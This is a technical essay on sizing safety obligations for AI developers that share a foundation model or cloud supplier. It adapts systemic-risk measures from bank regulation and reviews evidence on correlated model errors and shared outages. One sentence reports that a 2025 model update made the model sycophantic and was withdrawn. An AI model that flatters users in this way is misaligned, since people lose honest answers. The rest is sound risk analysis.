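# Aggregate-then-allocate and allocate-then-aggregate: sizing safety obligations for AI developers that share a point of failure

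## The regulator's problem and the concepts it needs

A systemic risk measure is a rule for calculating how much protection a group of connected firms needs as a whole, rather than how much each firm needs by itself. Mathematicians developed most of these rules for banks after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The rules are also useful for thinking about AI developers, because many of them rely on the same few suppliers. Several may build on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model that other firms adapt) or rent computing power from the same provider.

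Suppose three developers, A, B and C, build on the same foundation model. A regulator asks each for a risk assessment. Each developer shows that its failures are rare and that it holds enough insurance for them, and all three pass. Then a fault in the foundation model makes all three products fail on the same day, and the regulator faces the harm from three failures at once. No developer has misreported anything. The regulator just never asked how often they would fail together. (Overlapping failures do happen: ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026, though according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) nobody had confirmed a common cause.)

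The regulator must decide how large to make each developer's safety obligation when several developers share a failure channel. A *shared failure channel* is a common model or compute supplier through which one fault can make several developers fail. A developer's *safety obligation* is whatever the regulator requires of it. This can be financial cover, such as insurance, a bond or payments into a fund, or safeguards, such as tests, limits on access and the capacity to shut a system down. The mathematics comes from finance and so deals with cover. It does not apply unchanged to safeguards because, as Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, no reserve of money undoes an irreversible harm.

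### Own risk, common exposure and contagion

Developers can fail at the same time for quite different reasons, and the reason matters for the remedy.

A developer's *own risk* is the chance that it fails because of a problem specific to it, such as a bug in its own code. Two developers might fail this way in the same week, but only by coincidence. A *common exposure* is something that hits several developers directly, such as a fault in a model they share. In *contagion*, one developer's failure causes another's, perhaps because the second developer's software was calling the first one's product. *Aggregation operators for the measurement of systemic risk* (2014) distinguishes the last two by whether the original shock hit the later victim directly. In contagion it did not, and the later victim had looked healthy.

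*Systemic Risk with Exchangeable Contagion* (2015) describes a simple model in which *d* borrowers face *d* + 1 shocks, one for each borrower and one that makes all of them default together. Contagion arises when the shocks depend on one another. The paper distinguishes cases by what set off the event because that affects who should pay. The regulator can charge a firm that set it off, but there is a case for charging the community at large if the shock arose independently of all the firms. With AI, the supplier of the shared model is often another candidate.

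Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system, show that the technical remedies differ too. They model a fleet of AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions rather than only produce predictions. If a compromise starts at one agent and spreads along the links between agents, dividing the fleet into isolated segments confines it to one segment. Segmentation does not contain a fault in an AI model that every segment runs on, so the options are to prevent the fault or stop sharing the model. Their parameters are illustrative, not estimated from real deployments, but this conclusion follows from the structure of their mathematical model and does not depend on the parameter values.

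### A running example

An invented example with three developers makes the definitions easier to check. If developer A fails, it causes 60 units of harm; if B fails, it causes 30; and if C fails, it causes 10. A unit is any fixed amount of damage that money could compensate. Five outcomes are possible in the coming year.

| Event | Probability | Harm from A | Harm from B | Harm from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
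| Fault in the shared model | 1% | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| A fails alone | 1% | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B fails alone | 1% | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| C fails alone | 1% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Nothing | 96% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each developer therefore fails with probability 2%: 1% through the shared model and 1% on its own. This base case has no contagion, and the events are mutually exclusive, so two developers never fail by coincidence. The regulator tolerates uncovered harm up to an expected shortfall of 10 units over the worst 3% of cases.

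### Turning an uncertain loss into a number

A *risk measure* is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into one number, usually the cover needed to make the loss acceptable. One such rule is the average loss, which for A is 1.2 units (2% of 60). That is a poor guide to cover, because whenever A fails it causes fifty times as much. Another rule is the largest possible loss, which is 60 and would still be 60 if A failed once in a million years.

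*Expected shortfall* lies between these. It is the average loss in a stated worst fraction of cases, here the worst 3%. For A, the worst 3% consists of the 2% of cases in which it fails plus another 1% in which it does not, so the average is (2 × 60 + 1 × 0) / 3 = 40. When a loss either happens in full or not at all, and its probability is no larger than the tail, there is a shortcut:

expected shortfall = size of loss × probability of loss / size of tail

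One of Nagaraj and Lee's proofs uses the same step. The step gives 30 × 2% / 3% = 20 for B and 10 × 2% / 3% ≈ 6.7 for C. The *stand-alone* figures are therefore 40, 20 and 6.7.

An *acceptance set* is the set of uncertain outcomes that the regulator will tolerate. In the example, it contains every outcome with an expected shortfall of at most 10. A loss of 30 units with probability 1% only just qualifies. If each were the only developer, C's harm would qualify comfortably, but A's would not qualify. The acceptance set and the risk measure are equivalent, since the regulator can define the cover a loss needs as the smallest amount that brings the loss into the acceptance set.

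This only works neatly under *cash additivity*, the assumption that one unit of capital cancels exactly one unit of loss. If A sets aside 10 units, its expected shortfall falls from 40 to 30. But this subtracts 10 in every case, including the 1% case in the tail where A does not fail. The idle 10 units then count as a gain that offsets losses in the other cases. A regulator who counts only harm that nobody pays for, and gives no credit for idle money, would get (50 + 50 + 0) / 3, or about 33.3.

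*Diversification* is the reduction in risk that comes from spreading a loss over sources that do not fail together. If one developer carries a 60-unit exposure and fails with probability 2%, the expected shortfall over the worst 3% of outcomes is 40 units. If the exposure is split evenly between two such developers that never fail at the same time, the loss is 30 units with probability 4%. Every outcome in the worst 3% is then a loss of 30, so the expected shortfall falls to 30. If both developers rely on one model and always fail together, the expected shortfall is 40 again.

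Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this. In their model, each agent's harm is the sum of a common shock and a term of its own. As the number of agents grows without limit, their own terms average out but the common shock remains. With numbers like A's (a 1% chance of a shared 60-unit fault and an independent 1% chance of a developer's own 60-unit failure), the expected shortfall of the average harm per developer settles at 20.6 as more developers join. If every failure were independent, it would settle at 1.2, the average loss.

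A sensible risk measure should never penalise diversification. Expected shortfall meets that condition, but value-at-risk, which banks have long used, does not. At the same 3% level, value-at-risk is the smallest loss that a firm exceeds in no more than 3% of cases. Each of the three developers fails in only 2% of cases, so each has a value-at-risk of zero, but the three together have a value-at-risk of 10. An assessor using this measure would find no risk at any single developer, and so could not attribute the group's risk to any of them.

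To turn a measure for a single firm into a measure for a system, the regulator also needs an *aggregation function*, written Λ, which combines all developers' losses into one figure for system harm. The simplest choice is to add the losses, so that a shared-model fault counts as 60 + 30 + 10 = 100. Other choices don't let one firm's gains offset others' losses, or count extra harm when many firms fail together.

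### Why the stand-alone figures miss the shared fault

The calculation of 40, 20 and 6.7 used only the size of each developer's harm and its 2% chance of failing, not the first row of the table. One can rearrange the events and get the same figures.

Suppose the developers never fail together, and each fails alone with probability 2%. The stand-alone figures are still 40, 20 and 6.7, and the most harm a single failure can cause is 60 units. If the developers instead only ever fail together, with probability 2%, the stand-alone figures are again the same, but every failure causes 100 units of harm. The average total harm is also the same, 2 units, in these two cases and the base case. A regulator with only the three stand-alone assessments cannot tell which case it faces. If it assumes that failures are independent, it will put the chance of a triple failure at 2% × 2% × 2%, or eight in a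 million. In the base case the true chance is one in a hundred, more than a thousand times higher.

The regulator could add the stand-alone figures, which come to 66.7, and require that total. Biagini, Fouque and colleagues (2015), in *A Unified Approach to Systemic Risk Measures via Acceptance Sets*, point out that for a measure that respects diversification, the risk of summed losses never exceeds the sum of the separate risks. Assessing firms one at a time would therefore be prudent enough if system harm were just the sum of the firms' losses.

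But the guarantee assumes that spare cover at one firm can pay for losses at another, which Biagini and colleagues think unrealistic for separate firms. C's insurer will not compensate people whom A has harmed. There is also an incentive problem, which the finance papers have less reason to stress. The 66.7 stays the same whatever the developers share, so a developer that paid to move to a different model with the same 2% chance of failure would see no change in its requirement. Doldi and Frittelli (2021), in *Conditional Systemic Risk Measures*, call the sum of stand-alone risks a "very preliminary and naive assessment" of the system, which seems right for this purpose.

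The regulator also cannot easily repair the firm-by-firm method with better data. Even a formula that takes in the joint behaviour of all the developers and returns one requirement for each can still leave out their interactions. In *Can Nash inform capital requirements?*, Ararat and Feinstein (2025) cite their earlier proof that, under mild technical conditions, if such a formula is convex (roughly, if it rewards diversification), each firm's requirement can depend only on that firm's own position. The regulator therefore has to measure system-wide harm at some stage of the procedure, and must choose when.

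### Two orders of calculation

Write X for the list of uncertain losses at A, B and C, with losses counted as positive numbers. (The literature is split on this. Some of the papers count gains as positive, and so add capital where the formulas below subtract it.)

Under *aggregate-then-allocate*, the regulator combines all the losses first, finds the cover that the total needs, and then splits that cover among the developers:

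**find the smallest k such that Λ(X) − k is acceptable**

Under *allocate-then-aggregate*, the regulator gives each developer its own cover first and then tests the combined harm that remains. With m for the list of covers m<sub>A</sub>, m<sub>B</sub> and m<sub>C</sub>, the task is:

**find the smallest m<sub>A</sub> + m<sub>B</sub> + m<sub>C</sub> such that Λ(X − m) is acceptable**

The two formulas differ only in whether the cover enters outside Λ or inside it. When Λ is plain addition, the placement makes no difference, because taking 10 from one loss before adding gives the same result as taking 10 from the total. For most other choices of Λ, the placement does matter, and Feinstein, Rudloff and Weber (2015) note in *Measures of Systemic Risk* that one formula does not in general reduce to the other.

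To see why, suppose A holds 60 units of cover, B and C hold none, and B fails alone, causing 30 units of harm. On the aggregate-then-allocate view, the 60 units of cover exceed the harm, so nothing goes uncovered. On the allocate-then-aggregate view, the cover goes inside Λ, which adds up only the harm that each developer's own cover fails to meet. All 30 units of B's harm are then uncovered, and A's money goes unused. The example assumes *ring-fenced cover*, which the regulator fixes in advance for one developer and which the others cannot use. The alternative is a *pooled fund*, whose total is fixed in advance but which is paid out after the event to cover harm from any of the developers.

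In the finance literature, the two orders serve different purposes. Feinstein and colleagues interpret the aggregate-then-allocate figure as the cost of a bail-out, meaning the money needed to make the system acceptable after the damage has spread. They interpret the allocate-then-aggregate figure as capital regulation, which puts money into firms beforehand in the hope of preventing the damage. Ararat and Rudloff (2016), in *Dual representations for systemic risk measures*, take the same view and consider the allocate-first interpretation particularly useful to regulators. The distinction matters most where there is contagion, since capital at the first firm in trouble may protect the others. With a common exposure and no contagion, as in the running example, cover held in advance doesn't prevent damage and only determines who has money when the fault occurs.

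The two procedures also produce different results. Aggregate-then-allocate produces a single total and leaves its division open. Allocate-then-aggregate produces a set of acceptable lists of covers, from which the formula above selects the cheapest, but there may be more than one cheapest list, and it may not be fair. With either procedure, the regulator may therefore still need an *allocation rule*, a method for turning a total or a set of acceptable requirements into one figure for each developer.

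### Where the two orders come from

According to *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk* (Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi, 2013), bank regulation and the theory behind it mostly examined firms one at a time before 2008. Later authors credit this paper with the aggregate-first approach. It starts from conditions that a measure of risk for a whole economy should satisfy, most of them carried over from the theory for single firms. A new condition, preference consistency, requires that if a regulator prefers one pattern of losses across firms to another, it does so in every scenario. The paper proves that any measure satisfying these conditions splits into two parts: an aggregation function that combines the firms' losses within each scenario, and an ordinary single-firm risk measure that the regulator then applies to the combined figure. The aggregate-then-allocate formula adds cover to this result.

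Several groups introduced the allocate-first approach at nearly the same time in 2015. Feinstein and colleagues posted their paper in February, and Biagini and colleagues independently released a working paper about a month later. *Multivariate Shortfall Risk Allocation and Systemic Risk* (Armenti, Crépey and colleagues, 2015) develops a similar method and applies it to real data from a clearing house, an institution that stands between traders and guarantees their trades. Each member of a clearing house pays into a default fund, which can use one member's contribution to cover another member's losses. A clearing house can therefore set contributions by an allocate-first calculation and then pool the money.

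Biagini and colleagues extended this by letting the regulator fix the total today but decide who receives what only after seeing which scenario has occurred, as a lender of last resort might. Ararat and Feinstein treat this as a separate family. They call aggregate-then-allocate measures "insensitive" and allocate-then-aggregate measures with fixed covers "sensitive", depending on whether the aggregation step responds to the capital each firm holds.

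All of this work was about banks, though Chen and colleagues remarked that their framework would also suit other systems, such as power grids and supply chains. A foundation model and the developers who build on it look much more like a supplier and its customers than like banks that lend to one another.

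## Finding the shared channel and measuring its strength

The running example assumes that A, B and C share a model, and that a fault in it has a 1% chance of making all three fail. A real regulator starts out knowing neither. Developers may not know what their own suppliers depend on, and nobody publishes the probability of a shared fault. So the regulator has to trace who depends on what, and then estimate how often a fault in a shared component would make several developers fail at once.

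### Drawing the map

An inventory is a natural first step. For every product, each developer lists the model and version it uses, whether it calls the model over the internet or runs its own copy, who hosts the model, which outside tools and data the product relies on, and what takes over if one of these stops working. The regulator then reorganizes the lists by component to show which products depend on each one.

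*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, notes that nobody systematically tracks even basic figures such as the share of AI agents that rely on the same cloud companies or tools. It roughly estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud capacity that AI agents run on.

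The inventory has to identify the model underlying each service as well as the vendor. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, points out that different commercial services can run on the same model, so a fallback from a second vendor may have the same defect as the original. Some links aren't publicly documented. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A regulator could run the same comparison to check what developers declare.

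Four kinds of channel are worth separating, because different things can travel along them.

| Channel | What it can transmit | Which developers it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, through an interface or as copied weights | Loss of service, a shared error, a shared vulnerability, withdrawal of the model | Interface users all at once; holders of copies only for faults already in the copy |
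| The same cloud or chip supplier | Mostly loss of service, sometimes a vulnerability | Everyone in the affected facility or region, whatever model they use |
| The same tools, data or protocols | A vulnerability, wrong information, loss of a function | Everyone who has connected to them |
| Separately built models that behave alike | A shared error or a shared vulnerability | Possibly everyone, with no customer list to consult |

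(A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without its maker.)

Suppose A and B call the shared model through the supplier's interface, while C runs a downloaded copy. If the supplier's servers go down, A and B lose service but C does not. If the model gives dangerously wrong answers to some kind of question, all three are affected. The supplier can fix the model overnight for A and B, but C keeps the fault until it installs a corrected version. The 1% row in the running example represents a fault in the model itself, which is why it reaches C.

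The supplier's deliberate changes may also cause trouble. Trout and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update about a week later because many users found it sycophantic. Every product that followed the update changed with it. Retiring a model can have a similar effect, since many businesses must then move to one they have tested less.

Insurers sort these dangers by what makes the losses coincide. Trout and colleagues distinguish a *single point of failure*, where many customers depend on one component; *correlation*, where one outside trigger causes losses in separate deployments; and *systemic* losses, which arise when AI agents interact. Shared models, clouds and most shared tools are single points of failure. An attack technique that works on nearly every model counts as correlation, as does a flaw in an almost universally adopted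 protocol. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) draws a similar distinction between single-model and multi-model risk. The distinction matters because a regulator can question the owner of a single point of failure, but no such owner exists for similar behaviour in separately built models. Interaction effects are the contagion described in the previous section, and finding them requires the inventory to also record which products call one another.

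### Infrastructure outages

The clearest documented case of one fault reaching rival AI companies is the outage on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, whose network delivers about a fifth of the world's websites. A change to database permissions produced a configuration file with over 200 entries instead of the usual 60. The file exceeded a fixed limit in Cloudflare's software, which crashed when it loaded the file, according to ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company. The outage disrupted ChatGPT, OpenAI's video service Sora and, reportedly, Anthropic's Claude. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reported about five and a half hours of downtime. OpenAI and Anthropic train their own models, so a map that covered only models would have shown no link between them. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

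The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026 are harder to interpret. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, observed that outages are common but that it is unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to go down together. Anthropic's trouble began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, later confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", whom Xinhua's account does not name. Anthropic rents a SpaceX data centre, Colossus 1, for a reported $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

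So a common cause for Grok and Claude is plausible. But Anthropic reported only an "infrastructure issue" and named no supplier, and OpenAI traced its trouble to a routing error that began more than an hour later. From public information, a regulator could count that morning as one shared failure and one separate one, or as three failures that happened to overlap, and the choice would change its estimate of dependence. To decide between them, the regulator would need the right to ask the companies for the causes in confidence.

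These cases involve loss of service, which everyone notices within minutes. There is much less evidence on shared errors and vulnerabilities. Security researchers have found flaws that affected every customer of a widely used AI product, but Trout and colleagues say that most such flaws were discovered through research rather than large-scale attacks. They know of no universal weakness that has caused a major loss so far.

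### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Incidents provide little evidence about shared errors, so most of the evidence comes from tests. Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards and a hiring task. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

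Models that shared a developer or base architecture agreed on errors somewhat more often. On the larger leaderboard, the increase was 6.6 percentage points for two models from the same company and 7.6 points for two with the same base architecture. The company effect was 2.2 points on the smaller leaderboard, and there was no clear company effect in the hiring task, in which 20 models rated 1,800 résumé-job pairs. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, regardless of who made them. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors 13.5 points more often than two average models.

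Random choice is a low baseline for judging the 60% figure, because some wrong answers are especially tempting. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that agreement can be called excessive only relative to a baseline, and that the baseline depends on how hard the questions are, which researchers must infer from the same answers. Tempting wrong answers may also explain some of the accuracy effect, since accurate models err mainly on questions that have them. Models can also appear to share an error because the answer key is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question whose official answer was B, but all four models tested answered D.

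Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, applied a stricter test. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general, and counted only the agreement beyond that. They also measured how differently the models write, by checking how far a compression program could exploit patterns common to two models' texts. The excess agreement averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that wrote least alike, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Differences in the texts' meaning predicted almost nothing (0.141 against 0.139). Choosing models that write differently therefore seems to roughly halve the excess without removing it, and the regulator cannot identify those models from company names alone.

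Forecasting studies report higher correlations, but these deserve more suspicion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. When an unlikely event occurs, every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction, even if they all work independently.

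Programming offers a cleaner test, since a program either handles an input or fails on it. Before language models existed, Knight and Leveson showed that program versions written by separate teams can fail together, and *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) applies this finding to AI. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), programs written by different models often failed on the same inputs, and more so on unusual edge cases. The choice of model made the most difference and the wording of the prompt hardly any. The greater overlap on edge cases is a problem for a regulator concerned with rare events.

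The hiring task shows how imperfect correlation can affect a whole market. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of these shared rejections are correct, because some applicants suit none of the jobs.

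### Faults in copies and descendants

Failures are more strongly correlated among developers that use the same model, but not perfectly, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between separate runs of one model, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Under the usual formula, *n* correlated forecasters are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) independent ones. Ten copies of one model are therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters.

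There is little evidence on models adapted from other models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in support of the "component sharing hypothesis" that shared components lead to shared failures. The effect of a common architecture in the leaderboard data also supports this hypothesis. The most direct figure comes from two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds vision and appears to build on a relative of the other. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. This figure covers only one pair, and a regulator can't use it to estimate how much of a fault survives when a developer retrains the model on its own data.

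Blier-Wong describes an experiment to measure how much a shared model increases the dependence between its users' errors. Researchers would compare users of a shared model with users of separately trained ones, holding everything else fixed. They would then let each user retrain the shared model on their own data and measure how much of the added dependence remains.

### The beta factor

None of these percentages gives the regulator the probabilities used in the running example. A 60% rate of identical wrong answers on a test does not mean that 60% of harmful incidents will be shared. To get those probabilities from a map, the regulator can use a method from reliability engineering.

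Engineers who install two backup pumps of the same design know that one design flaw could stop both. The *beta factor* is the share of a unit's failures that come from a shared cause:

**beta = probability of failure from a shared cause / probability of failure from any cause**

In the running example, beta is 1% / 2% = 50% for each developer. In the simplest version, a shared cause stops every unit, so the chance that they all fail together is roughly beta times the chance that one fails: 50% × 2% = 1%. The two rearrangements in the previous section, where the developers never fail together or always do, have betas of 0% and 100%. Even a beta of 10% gives a 0.2% chance of a triple failure, 250 times the eight in a million that independence would imply.

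To estimate beta, the regulator checks each developer's incident log for incidents that came from a component on the map. It can estimate a separate beta for each channel. Engineers also use versions with extra parameters for faults that reach only some of the units, which would suit an interface outage that does not affect C.

However, beta is a poor target. Suppose A fixes enough of its own bugs to cut its chance of failing alone from 1% to 0.25%, while the shared fault stays as likely as before. A is now safer, but A's beta has risen from 50% to 80%. The regulator should therefore consider beta together with the probability of the shared fault.

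### The one-factor model

Banks have a different tool for loan portfolios, where one recession can hurt many borrowers. In the *one-factor model*, each borrower (here, each developer) gets a hidden score for the year:

**score = √ρ × common factor + √(1 − ρ) × own factor**

Both factors are random draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero. All developers share the common factor, while each developer's own factor is independent of the others. A developer fails if its score falls below a threshold, which is −2.05 for a 2% chance of failure. ρ is the correlation between two developers' scores. The developers fail independently when ρ is 0 and always fail together when it is 1.

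To fit the model to the running example, the regulator picks ρ so that any two developers fail together 1% of the time. That takes a ρ of about 0.85. (The correlation between the failures themselves, counted as 0 or 1, is only 0.49. It is easy to put one number where the other belongs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, admits to having done so in an earlier version and so exaggerating an effect more than tenfold.)

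The fitted model matches every developer's failure rate and every pair's joint failure rate, but it gives a probability of about 0.7% that all three fail, when the true figure is 1%. The gap grows with the number of developers. If ten developers share the same 1% fault and each also has a 1% chance of failing alone, the model predicts that all ten fail together about 0.27% of the time, while the true figure is still 1%.

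In the one-factor model, bad conditions raise every developer's chance of failing but don't make failure certain. Even in conditions so bad that only one year in a hundred is worse, the fitted model gives each developer about a 60% chance of failing, so some of them usually get through. A fault in a shared component tends to make every developer that relies on it fail at once. The one-factor model therefore seems reasonable for separately built AI models that all struggle as tasks get harder, but misleading for a single point of failure.

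### Why average correlation misses joint failure

No way of fitting the pairs can fully solve this, because the failure probabilities of each developer and each pair don't determine how often all three fail together. Suppose the three developers only ever fail two at a time: A with B in 1% of years, A with C in 1%, and B with C in 1%. As in the running example, each developer fails with probability 2%, each pair fails together with probability 1%, and the correlation between any two is 0.49. But the three never all fail together, whereas in the running example they do in 1% of years.

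Chen proves this for any group of three or more and then tests for it in data. Sixty-seven models from 21 providers tried the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A one-factor statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted 2.1%, and a version fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%. The shortfall in predicted joint failures was zero with two models and grew steadily as more were added, as in the ten-developer calculation above.

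The pattern recurred in programming, where 18 models all failed on the same 5 of 63 problems, about three times as many as predicted. It disappeared on 130 multiple-choice science questions, where there were no joint failures, presumably because at least one model always guessed right. When Chen asked 79 of the science questions without the options, every model failed on the same 10.

The explanation on offer is a *common-shock* model, which is the beta factor in other clothes. With probability *s* a question defeats every model, and otherwise each model fails independently with probability *q*. The chance that all *m* models fail is then:

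**s + (1 − s) × q<sup>m</sup>**

As *m* grows, the second term vanishes but *s* remains, so adding models never gets the total below *s*. This fits the data well, but 17 events are not many (the 95% interval for the 5.2% runs from 3.0% to 8.1%), and a few wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern. The programming result is less vulnerable to wrong answer keys because running the code decides the outcome, but it rests on only five events. The proof doesn't depend on data. It shows that average correlation cannot determine how often everyone fails, so the regulator has to estimate that rate directly.

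### What a short record cannot settle

The chance of a shared-model disaster is hard to estimate directly because there are so few events to count. Suppose the regulator has watched the market for ten years and seen none. That record had a 90% chance of occurring if the true annual chance is 1%, and a 99% chance if it is 0.1%, so it is only weak evidence for the lower figure. With 95% confidence, it rules out only annual chances above about 26%. Ruling out anything above 1% would take roughly 300 years without a disaster.

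Beta is no easier to estimate. If two of the four serious incidents in a developer's log came from a shared component, the natural estimate is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 93%. Changing one disputed attribution, such as Anthropic's on 3 September 2026, would move the estimate to 25% or 75%.

Small outages are common, but a record of servers going down for an hour is weak evidence about how often a model will give the same harmful advice to millions of people. Insurers can extrapolate from small hurricanes to large ones because both have a wind speed. For the failure of a shared model, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, see no obvious scale of severity, and they call the base rates sparse. The models in use also change while a regulator collects data, so a ten-year log would consist mostly of incidents in models that nobody uses any more.

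The regulator can split the probability into the chance that a fault occurs in the shared component and the chance that the fault, once it occurs, reaches each developer. For the first, it has to accept a wide range and carry the whole range through its later calculations. It can study the second without waiting for a disaster, by having developers switch off the shared model in a drill, or feed a known error into a test copy, and seeing which products fail.

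### What weakens the link

Such drills would probably find that many faults do not get through. Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup running with a different provider, and that providers maintain several families of models with different weaknesses. If so, an outage at one provider should seldom stop everybody. Leung and colleagues add that the second source must have real capacity. It could run short if all the first provider's customers switch to it on the same day.

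A backup also needs something to trigger it. When a service goes down, the switch can be automatic, but a confident wrong answer from a model gives the software no signal to switch. Suppose that, of the 1% in the running example, 0.6 percentage points are outages and 0.4 are silent errors. Working backups at all three developers would remove the outages. The chance of a triple failure would fall to 0.4%, each developer's failure probability to 1.4%, and beta to 29%.

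Staggered updates help with faults introduced by a change. In the Cloudflare case, chief executive Matthew Prince wrote that the oversized file went to all the machines in the network, and those machines refreshed their files every five minutes (quoted in Willison, 2025). If Cloudflare had sent the file to a few machines first, it would probably have lost only those. Similarly, if A adopts a new model version a month before B and C, a fault in that version affects only A at first, and B and C can learn of it before they switch.

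This works only if the supplier lets customers stay on a fixed version. Blier-Wong notes that a provider can change a model's settings without changing the version that customers see. Delaying an update that repairs a vulnerability also leaves customers exposed for longer. Trout and colleagues consider fast patching an underrated protection, because a hidden weakness has less time to do damage if suppliers rebuild much of the technology every few months.

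Developers also use a shared model differently. They retrain it, add their own filters and sell to different customers, so the same error may be harmless at one developer and serious at another. Blier-Wong concludes that common use alone does not establish identical decisions. However, a filter weakens the link between developers' failures less if it is a language model that misses the same errors.

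Using several suppliers is the most obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which combining models made failures less correlated but gave less than half the gain in reliability that independence would predict. The results depended heavily on which models they combined. Chen found that a mixture of equally good models beat repeated answers from the single best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. When the models differed in quality, a majority vote among three did worse than the best of the three alone, by 10 points on the harder questions.

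A regulator that pushes developers to use different models may thus lead some of them to choose worse ones. If C replaced the shared model with an unrelated, less reliable one, its own chance of failure might rise from 2% to 3%, while the harm from a fault in the shared model would fall from 100 units to 90. An assessment of C alone would include the higher chance of failure but miss the reduction in harm.

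## Choosing a measure of system harm and a tolerated level

With a map of the shared channels and a rough range for the chance of a shared fault, the regulator can list what might go wrong in a year. It must then choose an aggregation function, which measures how bad each outcome would be, and an acceptance set, which defines how much harm to tolerate. Aggregate-then-allocate and allocate-then-aggregate both need these choices, which can matter more than the order because neither method counts harm that the aggregation function leaves out.

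### Ways to add up harm

Overbeck and Schindler (2021), in *Scalar systemic risk measures and Aumann-Shapley allocations*, collect the main aggregation functions. They require that a larger loss at any firm never lowers the total, and that the function is convex, meaning that the total for the average of two loss patterns is never higher than the average of their two totals.

The simplest function is the plain sum:

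**Λ(x) = x<sub>A</sub> + x<sub>B</sub> + x<sub>C</sub>**

Here a gain is a negative loss. If B fails and causes 30 units of harm in a year when A makes a profit of 50, the sum is −20, and the system seems to have had a good year. Biagini and colleagues object to offsetting one firm's loss with another's gain. Their objection is even stronger when the losses fall on third parties, because the people B harmed have no claim on A's profit. The public benefits of AI products are a good reason to allow the products, but the measure shouldn't count those benefits, because they don't reduce the cover that injured people need.

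The usual repair is to count losses only:

**Λ(x) = x<sub>A</sub><sup>+</sup> + x<sub>B</sub><sup>+</sup> + x<sub>C</sub><sup>+</sup>**

The plus sign means "this number if it is positive, otherwise zero". B's failure now counts as 30 whatever A earns. In the running example no developer makes a gain, so the two sums are equal until the regulator assigns cover. After that, a developer's unused cover looks like a gain, and only the second function stops it from cancelling another developer's harm.

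A regulator may want to ignore small losses. Overbeck and Schindler give a version that counts only the part of each firm's loss above a threshold *b*:

**Λ(x) = (x<sub>A</sub> − b)<sup>+</sup> + (x<sub>B</sub> − b)<sup>+</sup> + (x<sub>C</sub> − b)<sup>+</sup>**

This is a poor choice when developers share a model. If *b* is 20 and ten developers of C's size all fail together, they cause 100 units of harm and the function returns zero. Applying the threshold to the total avoids the problem:

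**Λ(x) = (x<sub>A</sub><sup>+</sup> + x<sub>B</sub><sup>+</sup> + x<sub>C</sub><sup>+</sup> − 80)<sup>+</sup>**

Another function puts an exponential penalty on losses at members that the regulator considers critical, such as a developer whose product runs in hospitals:

**Λ(x) = e<sup>γ × (losses at critical members)</sup> − 1 + (losses at other members)**

The number γ controls how steeply the penalty rises. The table applies these functions to the running example, with γ = 0.1.

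| Event (1% each) | Losses only | Each loss above 20 | Total above 80 | Exponential, A critical | Exponential, all critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the shared model | 100 | 50 | 20 | 442 | 22,025 |
| A fails alone | 60 | 40 | 0 | 402 | 402 |
| B fails alone | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 19 |
| C fails alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
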